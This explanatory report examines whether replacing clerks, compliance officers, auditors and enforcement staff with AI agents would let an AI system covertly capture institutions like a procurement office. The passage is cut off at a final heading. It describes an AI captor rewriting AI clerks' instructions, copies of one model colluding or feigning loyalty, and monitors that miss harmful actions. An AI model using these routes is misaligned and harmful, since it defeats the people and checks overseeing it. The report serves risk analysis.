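# Whether Automating Clerical, Compliance, Audit and Enforcement Jobs Makes Institutions Easier for AI to Capture

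## What it means to capture an institution, and which jobs stand in the way

Institutional capture means gaining effective control over an institution's decisions while its offices, rules and outward forms stay in place. An institution here is a lasting organisation with recognised authority, such as a ministry, court, bank, regulator or company. A captured ministry still has its minister, letterhead and annual accounts, but its decisions serve somebody else's aims.

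Scholars have mostly studied capture by people. An AI system with its own aims might also attempt it, since capture offers power without soldiers or weapons. The attempt might fail because an institution's employees would notice and refuse to go along, but only while people do the work. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks, can take over the jobs of clerks, compliance officers, auditors and enforcement officers. Agents that do work an employee used to do are called AI staff. Whether AI staff would notice and refuse is a separate question from whether people would.

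### Capture, coups and lobbying

The term "state capture" dates from the 1990s, when researchers used it to describe private businesspeople in post-Soviet countries who bought favourable rules from officials. Saunders and Malone's *State Capture*, a guide for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, defines it more broadly, as individuals or groups influencing or controlling state institutions so that public power serves their private interests at the public's expense. The captors may be inside the institution, outside it, or both, and they may control only part of it, through a few well-placed individuals. The usual captors include family dynasties, drug cartels and foreign governments, but not software. Even so, an AI system that steered a ministry's decisions would be doing much the same thing, though its aims might have nothing to do with money.

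*State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) borrows a requirement from Carpenter and Moss, who study regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its own regulator to its interests. They say that anyone claiming capture must show that the captor intended the result and acted to bring it about. Without that evidence, a policy that enriches someone may be merely incompetent. The requirement makes capture hard to prove from the inside. An employee may see the same company win four contracts in a row, but that could have many causes.

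A coup, the more familiar way to take over a state, differs from capture in its openness. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the chief executive. They set no minimum number of deaths, and most coups are bloodless, so violence is not quite what separates a coup from capture. A coup has a date, and Powell and Thyne count it a success if the plotters hold power for seven days. Capture mostly proceeds by small steps, as Saunders and Malone observe, and some of the steps may be lawful. The chief executive can stay in office throughout and can even be the captor, a case that Powell and Thyne leave out of their count of coups.

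Ordinary lobbying is at the other end. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, a survey by the intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes lobbying as a necessary part of democratic life because it can bring officials expertise that they lack. An official remains free to turn down a lobbyist's case, but a captor has taken that freedom away, perhaps by bribing the official, choosing who gets the post, or controlling what the official gets to read. The distinction is hard to police in practice. Of the 29 countries that the OECD found with a working lobbying register, only 12 make lobbyists disclose which law or regulation they are trying to influence.

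Capture is covert when the institution's members and overseers do not recognise it while it is happening. Resistance means the institution detects the attempt and stops, exposes or reverses it. Absorption means the institution keeps working normally while carrying out the captor's aims as its own business. Payments still go out on time, and the steered decisions look like all the others. Many cases would fall between the two, with one department captured and another still raising questions.

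### The four checking roles

Checking roles are the clerical, compliance, audit and enforcement jobs whose holders see or must approve what the institution does. Noticing is recognising that something is wrong. Refusing is declining to carry out, sign or pass on an action. Defection is breaking with the institution's course by refusing, delaying, leaking or reporting.

A clerk sees a file early and close up, including the form, the attached quotations, the supplier's bank details and the name of anyone who rang to hurry it along. Handling hundreds of similar files also gives the clerk a sense of what a normal one looks like. The clerk has a small but immediate power to block, because a file sent back or left at the bottom of the tray does not move until somebody overrules or bypasses the clerk.

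A compliance officer checks the file against rules. The *Compliance Officers* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US occupational database, covers examining and investigating whether laws and regulations are followed. Its sample job titles include "Motor Vehicle Clerk", so the job overlaps with clerical work. The officer can withhold clearance, which usually stops a file outright. But the officer looks for what the rules cover, so a captor who has read them can prepare a file that passes.

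Auditors review many files together after the fact, so they may see patterns that no clerk could spot, such as one supplier winning every contract just below the threshold for review. Internal audit is the independent third line in the Three Lines Model, after operational managers and then risk and compliance specialists. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, updated the model in July 2026 in its *Statements of Position*. To stay independent, internal auditors should not decide how managers respond to a risk or carry out the response for them, according to the OECD's *Reforming Public Procurement*. Auditors outside the institution often lack that power too. Canada's Auditor General can investigate government purchases and report to the legislature and the public but cannot compel anyone to act, although the OECD describes the office as very influential.

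An enforcement officer acts on what the others find, by freezing a payment, fining a company, banning it from future contracts or passing the case to prosecutors. This officer sees fewer files than anyone else, mainly ones already flagged, but has the strongest powers over them. A captor needs the clerk to process and the compliance officer to sign, but it mostly needs the enforcement officer to do nothing. Inaction is common even without a captor. Of 427 foreign bribery cases that the OECD reviewed in a 2014 study, many of them about public contracts, only two led to a ban on bidding. A captor might also want the officer to act against its competitors, and then the officer's refusal would be an obstacle.

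Organisations deliberately split these jobs. Under *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, managers assign different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods, so that nobody controls every key part. GAO tells managers to consider preventive checks, which stop a bad payment from happening, before detective checks, which find it later. Clerks and compliance officers mostly do preventive work. Auditors do detective work, which is of little use unless somebody corrects the problem in time. GAO acknowledges that two or more employees can defeat the separation of duties by colluding. A captor therefore has to win over several people or get the file past each of them separately.

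### Two captors

This report is mainly about capture by an AI system pursuing its own aims. It compares this with capture by a human leader who commands obedient AI, the central worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could seize power. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI that does those jobs loyally would end this dependence.

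The same checking roles matter whether the captor is a human or an AI, because either one needs someone to make the institution's routine entries, approvals and payments. If a person does that work, they may refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written by a group of legal scholars for Lawfare, lists what helps American officials resist a president. They have legal protection at work if they refuse to break the law, a later administration might prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The list is about resisting a president, but those commitments would also help officials resist an AI.

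The two captors do test the checks in different ways. A minister who wants contracts steered can simply give the order. Staff can easily notice this, but they will find it hard to refuse the person who controls their promotions. An AI system has no such authority, at least at first, so it has to keep people from noticing by making the steered contract look like ordinary work. A clerk who discovered that software was rigging tenders would probably feel little inclination to help it.

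The cases can also overlap. Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the institution while working for somebody else, as a human spy would. Forethought also says that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only seem obedient, and that those systems might later take power for themselves.

### One contract in an office of 40

Suppose a ministry's procurement office, which buys its goods and services, has 40 staff: 24 clerks and buyers, eight compliance officers, five auditors and three enforcement officers. (Auditors would normally sit outside the office to keep their independence, but including them keeps the example simple.) A captor wants the office to steer contracts to companies the captor controls. The captor could be the minister or an AI system that the ministry uses to plan its spending.

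The contract is for three years of maintenance on the ministry's vehicles and is worth €4 million. The captor's moves here follow the OECD's list of corruption risks at each stage of a public purchase.

1. **The request.** A clerk receives an instruction to open a file for a new maintenance contract, though the old one has a year left to run. The clerk can notice the overlap, and can refuse to open the file until someone explains the need.
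2. **The specification.** A buyer gets a draft that requires a workshop within ten kilometres of each of the ministry's six depots. Only one company has that, and the captor owns it. A buyer who knows the trade may notice, and can refuse to issue the draft as it stands.
3. **The procedure.** The file claims extreme urgency, which would let the office skip open competition. A compliance officer has to clear the exception. This is a strong place to refuse, because the exception needs a written justification and the officer can find it inadequate without accusing anyone of anything. Suppose the officer does so, and the contract goes to open tender.
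4. **The bids.** Four arrive. Two are cover bids, which come from other companies that the captor controls and which it has priced to lose. The clerk who logs them may notice the same spelling mistake in both, and can refuse to pass them on as genuine. Knowing who owns the bidders would settle the matter, but outsiders such as journalists and losing competitors now find that harder to check. The share of OECD member countries that require a central register of companies' real owners, open to the public, fell from 48% in 2022 to 25% in 2025, according to the OECD, largely because the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access.
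5. **The scoring.** Two buyers score the bids, on the principle that four eyes are better than two. Either can notice that the winning bid earns full marks for something trivial, and either can refuse to sign the score sheet.
6. **The award.** A budget holder who took no part in the scoring approves the spending. This person sees a summary and a recommendation, so there is less to notice here, but withholding the signature stops everything.
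7. **The work and the invoices.** Six months in, an amendment adds tyres to the contract and raises the price by a third. A compliance officer can question it. Later a clerk matches an invoice to the vehicle list, finds repairs to four cars that the ministry sold last spring, and can refuse to pay.
8. **The audit.** An auditor examines a sample of closed files. If this one is in the sample, the auditor may notice the amendment, the cover bids and the captor's other contracts together. The money has gone by then. The auditor can refuse to call the file clean, and can report it.
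9. **The sanction.** An enforcement officer receives the auditor's report and can ban the company from future contracts, or refuse an order to drop the case. The captor would be content with a long delay.

Perhaps a dozen of the 40 handle this contract, but a captor who wants a steady flow of contracts will eventually have to get past most of the others too. Across that many people, even a small chance that each will defect adds up, provided that they judge independently and that whoever notices a problem is also willing to refuse. It helps the captor that nearly every oddity in the file has an innocent explanation. Depots do need workshops nearby, and vehicle lists go out of date. It also helps that nobody has both the whole file and the time to read it until the auditor arrives.

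AI staff could take over the 40 jobs while the office's flow chart keeps the same nine points. An AI clerk could check every invoice against the vehicle list without tiring, and GAO already considers automated checks generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. The legal scholars in Lawfare expect that AI agents in government would by default neither resist an order nor leak. Would an office with this staff resist the captor or absorb it?

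## The view that institutions would resist because people staff them

Sceptics of AI takeover would expect the office of 40 to resist, because some of its staff would notice and object. Most of these writers had in mind an AI that tries to conquer or exterminate humanity, which would be much easier to notice than one steering a vehicle maintenance contract, so their reasons apply only partly to the contract case.

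### What the sceptics say

The journalist Timothy B. Lee came closest to giving the whole argument, in a comment below one of his articles in the newsletter Understanding AI. He was answering a blog post that imagined AI systems building enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee wrote that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would need a large factory. That would require a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. The AI would also need skilled workers, who would work out what they were building. Some would report it, and the government would probably shut the factory down before the AI's robot army became dangerous. A remote Pacific island would be little better, since the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

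In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that an AI with no body needs people for every physical act, and that people are hard to predict and harder to control. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and relied on a chain of informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trick their management software into raising prices. These examples show that people can spoil a plan, but they are weak evidence that people would expose one. Putin's subordinates misled him, and the invasion went ahead anyway. An AI that had captured a procurement office could tolerate a good deal of similar deception if the contracts kept coming.

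*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that an AI's power may depend on what society allows it to do. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) A person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, a vote, an income or the presidency. If AI systems also get their power by dealing with society, it will depend on what people grant them. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own no property, cannot vote, are not paid and are widely distrusted, so they gain little power even though they want it. The main remaining danger in that world is that they persuade people to hand over power. Grace presents this as a gap in the case for AI risk, but still considers the risk a reasonable concern.

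In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They discount experiments that seem to suggest otherwise, because the subjects lost nothing by being persuaded, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity. The prediction matters for the procurement office, where a clerk who knowingly approves a false invoice risks being fired and perhaps prosecuted.

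### The argument step by step

None of these writers states every step. Reconstructed from the parts they do give, and applied to institutions, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI without soldiers or weapons can gain power only by getting institutions to act for it.
2. Institutions act through many people, who process, approve and check what they do.
3. In a capture of any size, some of those people will notice that something is wrong.
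4. Some of those who notice will defect.
5. A few defections are enough to expose the capture or stall it.

So an AI probably cannot capture a large institution covertly and keep hold of it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, at least for an institution as it works today. An article in Scientific American reaches similar conclusions even about human extinction: an AI trying to cause it would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing long enough to succeed.

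Step 3 is weaker for a quiet capture than for a robot army. Lee's factory workers can see the evidence directly, but the ministry's clerks see only an invoice. Another reader of Understanding AI made much the same objection using an Amazon warehouse, where staff pick and pack items as the software directs. A rogue AI that controlled the software could send goods wherever it liked without the packers knowing. Clerks and auditors see more than packers do, but how much more depends on how the institution divides the work.

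Step 4 has precedents, such as the South Korean officers who deliberately delayed carrying out martial-law orders in December 2024. Step 5 needs other people to act on what the defectors tell them. One commenter on Lee's article was confident that they would, and expected the first sign of an AI plot to unite even Republicans and Democrats. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that warnings are unlikely to be clear. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and do not realise that mercury is the poison. Warnings of covert capture would be less clear than warnings of most AI disasters, because a clerk who reports a rigged tender gives people reason to suspect the supplier or the minister well before they suspect the software.

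How well the argument holds depends on how many people are involved and how likely each of them is to defect.

### How many people it takes to expose a secret

The same reasoning is a familiar reply to conspiracy theories. The philosopher Brian Keeley thought nobody could hide an explosive secret in a modern bureaucracy for long, because bureaucracies have "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross calls this the argument from loose lips.

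Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put numbers on it. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to know how long people could hide a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. His model fits on one line:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one person leaks it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats that as a yearly rate of exposure and multiplies it by t, the number of years. The exponential, "exp", converts the result into L(t), the probability that the secret is exposed within t years. The model assumes that p never changes, that people leak independently of each other, and that one leak is enough to expose the secret.

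To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- **PRISM.** In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was spying on internet users on a vast scale. The programme had run for about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it.
- **The Tuskegee study.** The US Public Health Service observed African-American men in Alabama who had syphilis, and from the 1940s withheld the penicillin that would have cured them. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. Grimes allowed 25 years and 6,700 people.
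- **The FBI laboratory.** Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him, and the scandal broke in 1998. Grimes allowed six years and 500 people.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p, the chance per person per year of a leak. PRISM and Tuskegee both give about 4 in a million. The FBI case gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the PRISM figure, 4.09 in a million, because it was the lowest and so the most favorable to keeping a conspiracy secret.

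The formula gives these chances of exposure within ten years:

| People who know | PRISM rate (4.09 in a million) | FBI rate (245 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 40 | 0.16% | 9% |

At the PRISM rate, the chance of exposure falls almost in proportion to headcount. Cutting the headcount by a factor of 20, from 1,000 people to 50, cuts the chance by a factor of nearly 20. With p this small, the formula gives nearly the same result as multiplying ten years by 1,000 people by 4.09 in a million, which is 4.1%. For 10,000 people, multiplication gives 41%, which overstates the chance because it also counts leaks that would come after the secret was already out.

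Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but he based this on how many people could share a secret while keeping the risk of exposure below 5%. For ten years, the limit was 1,257 people. A 5% chance of exposure in a decade is very little protection for an institution that relies on its staff to expose a capture. A 50% chance within ten years would take about 17,600 people at the PRISM rate, or about 290 at the FBI rate. Ross calculates that a conspiracy of 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century.

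The original formula is right only while N stays the same. Five weeks after the paper came out, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced it with a version that adds up the risk as N changes:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. Some of the original curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The correction does not affect the table above, which assumes a constant N, but it does matter for an institution that is losing staff.

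### Objections to the numbers

Ross objects that the value of p rests on a single case. Perhaps other conspirators are more discreet than the NSA was, or threaten each other with harsher punishment. Adding more cases would not solve the problem, because researchers can study only secrets that somebody exposed, and the others may have stayed hidden because fewer people leak them. Grimes had granted that this could make his estimate of p too high, but he thought his other assumptions more than offset it, since he had chosen ones that favoured the conspirators wherever he could.

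One of those assumptions was that everyone in the organisation knew. He acknowledged that far fewer than 30,000 people at the NSA probably knew about PRISM. If the real number was 300, each of them was about 100 times as likely to leak as his estimate implies. Counting everybody therefore gives a cautious estimate of p from an old scandal, but it isn't cautious to count everybody again when applying the model to a new case, because that includes staff who would never see anything.

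*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) argues that conspirators in medical science cannot confine a secret to a few insiders, because other scientists check and investigate any important claim for themselves. That seems right about vaccines, but no outside researchers check a ministry's vehicle maintenance contract, and an auditor may never sample it. The paper also varied the chance that each conspirator leaks (p) a hundredfold and the number of conspirators from 25,000 to a million, and found that a secret could last only if both were small. Even the low end of that range is far larger than an office of 40.

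Ross also disputes the assumption of independence. A person who has kept a secret for nine years will probably keep it for a tenth, and senior conspirators can frighten many junior ones into silence at once. Both effects would make exposure less likely than the formula suggests. Dependence might also make exposure more likely, if one clerk's complaint encourages the next clerk to speak. One leak is not always enough, however. Ross gives the example of a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar. Whitehurst's letters are a better example, because he was an expert who complained persistently and his superiors still ignored him for years.

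The formula also treats the chance of a leak in one year as a rate, so the rate can never exceed one exposure a year, however many people know. That is why the largest conspiracies Grimes modelled in 2016 all took just over three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In 2021 he worked in weeks, and the drug companies reached 95% in 45 weeks. The choice of unit hardly matters for groups of 10,000 or fewer.

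The biggest mismatch between the model and the procurement office may favour the sceptics. Grimes's N people are conspirators, and he assumes most are committed to keeping the secret. The 40 staff have no such commitment to the captor. Many would never notice the capture, but one who did would have less reason to keep quiet than a participant. The model also leaves out journalists, losing bidders and other outsiders, who can only add to the chance of exposure.

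Exposure within ten years would have an even chance if each of the 40 had about a 1 in 560 chance each year of noticing the capture and exposing it. That is more than 400 times the PRISM rate and about seven times the FBI rate. Such a rate does not seem far-fetched for honest people who handle the files every day, but Grimes's cases cannot show whether it is realistic, because they concern people who kept their own organisation's secrets. His model supports the general claim that more people means more risk for the captor much better than it supports any particular level of protection.

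### Whom N counts

All these calculations take N as given. Step 2 of the argument is that institutions act through many people, which is true of a ministry today. But the conclusion also requires that those people still hold their posts and still see the work when the captor makes its attempt. Most of the sceptics do not state this premise.

Grace comes close to this view when discussing corporations. The usual argument for AI risk seems to apply to corporations too, since they pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can. Yet few people expect them to end the world. One explanation Grace considers is that they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in". If that explanation is right, it is reassuring only as long as humans do the corporation's work.

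Lee seems to have seen the difficulty too. In a later reply in the Understanding AI discussion, the writer, apparently Lee again, agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy was to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. Few people would count a ministry's invoice desk as key infrastructure, so the remedy probably wouldn't stop clerical work like this from being automated.

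Narayanan and Kapoor predict something close to the premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they forecast that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They do not expect a person to approve every decision, because they think that arrangement usually leads the person to approve decisions without checking them, or loses out to a less safe competitor. They put more faith in audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If their forecast is right, the procurement office would keep some people, but perhaps not the clerk who matches invoices to the vehicle list.

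Grimes's corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much replacing staff with AI would reduce the chance that someone exposes a capture. Suppose that 1,000 people in an institution could expose a capture, and that the institution replaces them with AI staff at a steady pace until none are left after ten years. At the PRISM rate, the chance that one of them exposes the capture in that time is 2%, compared with 4% if they had all stayed. At the FBI rate, it is 68%, compared with 89%. After the tenth year, the cumulative chance of exposure stops rising unless the AI staff can expose a capture too.

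## The view that automation removes the people who would resist

Several legal scholars and AI researchers expect automation to remove the staff who might otherwise expose a capture. Most of them worry about a president or chief executive with obedient AI, but much of their reasoning also applies to an AI with its own aims. These are mainly forecasts. The research agenda in Lawfare acknowledges that AI has not yet transformed the US executive branch. However, a federal inventory listed 1,818 uses of AI that agencies had deployed or were piloting by April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

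### What changes when AI staff take over the file

In the vehicle maintenance contract, a clerk compares an invoice with the vehicle list and finds repairs to four cars that the ministry sold last spring. If the ministry replaced the clerk with an AI, the AI might well spot the four cars faster from the same documents. If it is trained or instructed to return mismatched invoices, it returns this one. But someone could instruct it to assume the list is out of date whenever the supplier provides a signed job sheet, and it would then pay the invoice if it had the sheet. A human clerk might follow the same instruction, but might also wonder who wanted it, or complain about it over lunch to a buyer who had noticed something else.

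To steer a steady flow of contracts, the captor previously had to get past most of 40 people. Now it has to influence one or two models, which it could do through the company that trains them, the officials who write their instructions, or the records they read. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an article about the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, compares civil servants to ballast, because their numbers and long service make government slow to change course. Swapping one AI for another, or rewriting its rules, would be much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of people. A single changed prompt could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group. A regulator's AI could start or stop looking at a particular company because a leader wanted it to. The article adds that a few companies control the most widely used models, that outsiders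 cannot see the changes these companies make, and that politicians can pressure them.

An AI captor might not need to pressure anyone. If the ministry's planning system already drafts the instructions for the AI clerks, which would be a natural way to save work, it could add the line about job sheets itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI persuasion is less reassuring if the AI doesn't have to persuade a human clerk.

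The ministry would probably keep some people to approve or override what the AI staff do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that these people will approve decisions without checking them, and suggests looking for officials who never override the system or who approve files faster than anyone could read them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes another worry, from earlier research, that a digitalised workplace could take away everybody's ability to disobey, including that of the people still working there. A clerk can delay a paper file by leaving it at the bottom of the tray. But if the payment software releases every invoice after 24 hours unless someone enters an approved reason code, a clerk with only a vague suspicion may have no code to enter.

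### A workforce that obeys one leader

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the best-known version of the argument. A leader has to earn people's allegiance and keep it, whereas developers could make an AI workforce "singularly loyal", so that it obeys one person or a small group. Forethought does not think this would happen by default, since it expects people to demand that government AI follow the law. But it describes three ways it might happen anyway:

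- A popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.
- A military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict.
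- An AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity.

In the company example, the managers want productive engineers and get a system that will also carry out unethical but legal instructions, even if nobody is planning a coup. Forethought thinks leaders could often get their way because they have real authority and because it is hard to specify when an AI should disobey them, for example in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about what is legal. Forethought is especially concerned about loyal AI in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

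In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that would-be autocrats currently need an ideology or another justification that their helpers can rally behind, which limits what they can openly do. AI staff would not need one, and not all of them would have to be loyal. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a crisis. Someone who had captured a procurement office would benefit in the same way from enforcement staff who did nothing.

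Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the US Department of Justice, thinks the main limit on presidents has always been practical. Staff delay, misread guidance, quietly resist, or simply do not know what the president wants. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could remove this limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. A president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo against the president's preferences, and could supply a presidential opinion on matters the president may never have thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. A person who captured an institution could use such a proxy to control decisions as small as the specification for a maintenance contract, and an AI that captured one could presumably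 do so without a proxy.

Rozenshtein also co-wrote the agenda in Lawfare, which identifies four dangers of an executive branch run with AI. The first is less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders, which matters more for a minister who has to give orders than for an AI captor that avoids giving any. The second is less exposure of scandals, which would help either captor. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the NSA's surveillance, and officials might increasingly give their most controversial work to AI because it will not leak. The third is that AI agents could act too quickly for a court to stop them, leaving the people they harmed to seek a remedy afterwards. The fourth is that it may be hard to tell who is behind an AI agent's online actions. This would particularly help an AI captor, because investigators would be inclined to look for a person.

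Two related works by the same group explain why AI staff might obey orders that people would refuse. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that developers train to be loyal but not to respect the law. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so fear of prosecution would not make it refuse. Henchmen at a tax agency could choose political opponents for audit and leave no record of a conscious decision to do so. The article *Law-Following AI* says that AI agents in government may be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders unless developers design them to follow the law. It treats obedience as a design choice, so the danger depends on who makes that choice. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that the company that built the agents could make it, and might direct them to enforce some laws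 and ignore others to suit its business.

Staff who obey only the minister should be an obstacle to an AI captor, but it could still succeed in at least two ways. First, it might obtain the minister's credentials or write instructions that the minister signs without reading. Second, the staff might only seem loyal, as in the coups that Forethought thinks could end with the AI taking power for itself.

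### Institutions that no longer need people

Michael Livermore, a law professor, worries less about who commands the AI than about what remains of the institution. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, his piece in The Regulatory Review, uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support institutions that are still genuinely human, and "algoarchy" for government that has lost the places where people could resist. Keeping a few people is not enough to prevent an algoarchy. Isolated workers who click "approve" have only formal control, whereas a human institution has people who argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and drag their feet.

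Livermore's first example is very close to the office of 40. Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will choose the suppliers for all its contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible, since corruption in Albanian procurement is a known problem. But procurement also lets local officials respond to their communities and build alliances that might challenge the government, and a system that ends favouritism could end that too. The officials' discretion is awkward to defend, because it lets them help a cousin as well as a neglected community. Even so, a government that removed it would rely heavily on whoever controls the avatar.

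Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and must keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A government that lives on oil money can be less responsive to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state could become somewhat like this while still holding elections, without anyone plotting it or any AI disobeying.

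Institutions would automate for ordinary reasons. AI administrators would be cheaper and faster, other countries would be using them, and they would not take bribes or build power bases. Kulveit and colleagues say the outcome needs no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. It would not count as capture, since nobody would have taken control, but it would make capture easier. Few people left in the institution would understand its decisions, and they would be used to accepting decisions they could not explain.

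### Why checks might work worse on AI staff than on people

People also have their own aims, and institutions have long relied on them to check each other. One reason this might not work with AI staff is that AI systems are much more alike than people are. A conspiracy of thousands of people would probably include someone who objected, as the sceptics say, but thousands of AI staff might all be copies of a few models that companies had trained in similar ways. They could share goals, or make the same choice without discussing it.

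This similarity results from how companies build AI. Training a capable model is expensive and copying it is cheap, so it makes sense to train one general model and use it in as many jobs as possible. Extra training for particular jobs would add some variety, but the copies would still share most of what they had learned. A ministry could buy its AI clerks from one company and its AI auditors from another. That would help, unless the two models shared an interest in empowering AI at people's expense and reached an agreement, which is much easier for two or three parties than for 3,000.

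The effect can be large. Suppose that a dozen people handle the vehicle contract, and that each independently has a 10% chance of noticing the capture and defecting. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If one model with the same 10% chance fills all 12 posts and its copies always act alike, the chance stays at 10%. With three such models that act independently of each other, it is 27%. A model might be far more likely than a person to notice and report the capture, but a single model would need a 72% chance to protect the ministry as well as the dozen people did. In reality the copies would see different documents and so would not act exactly alike, and experiments will have to show how similar their behavior is.

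People may also be unable to tell whether AI staff are plotting. If a human clerk accuses a buyer of taking bribes, an investigator can look at the buyer's bank account. But if an AI auditor accuses the AI buyers of steering contracts, the accusation proves little by itself, because developers could train a model to make such accusations or to deny them. If the work is too complicated for people to check, there may be no other evidence to settle the question. The ministry might also find it easier to conclude that the auditor is malfunctioning.

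The same difficulty affects AI systems that monitor other AI systems, even when none of them are colluding. Suppose developers reward a monitor for flagging what human graders recognise as wrongdoing. A capable enough system could take harmful actions that the graders would approve even after careful inspection, and the monitor would have learned that flagging such actions earns no reward.

The vehicle contract is a poor example of this, because anyone can check whether the ministry still owns four cars. The problem would be worse with a model that scored thousands of suppliers on hundreds of measures, or one that rated the risk of a bank's loans. A captor would probably choose to work through models like those.

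### Why the captured institution would keep working

Automation that removed resistance would not necessarily leave an institution weak. A captor would have little use for an institution that no longer functioned, because it needs banks to honour the institution's payments and courts to enforce its contracts. Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, expect decay instead, and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that institutions adapt through relationships among the people inside them, and that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other.

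When people refuse to cooperate, they usually cause visible disruption. If half the procurement office resigned in protest, invoices would pile up, suppliers would complain and reporters would ask why. AI staff who carried out the captor's instructions would cause no such disruption. The ministry would keep its legal authority and its budget, and most of its contracts would still go to the best bidder. A sensible captor would want those contracts handled impeccably, because people are less likely to look closely when results are good. This is absorption, in which the steered contract passes through the same nine points as the properly awarded ones.

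Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar for whole states. A government run largely by AI might look efficient and even benevolent, with less petty corruption and better services. Politicians would still appear to make the decisions, but they would increasingly depend on AI for advice on what laws to pass and even what the law is.

Good results would also give managers a reason to automate more. Livermore expects the pressure to use algorithms in new areas to grow as the algorithms improve, according to The Regulatory Review. If an AI invoice desk costs less and clears its backlog, the finance director will probably ask why compliance still has eight people. Each post the ministry automates removes a person who might have objected, so the captor may only have to wait. Automation would also become harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing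 in skills once they think AI will take over the work. A ministry that wanted human clerks again in ten years' time might struggle to find anyone who knew the job.

### Courts, journalists, rivals and voters

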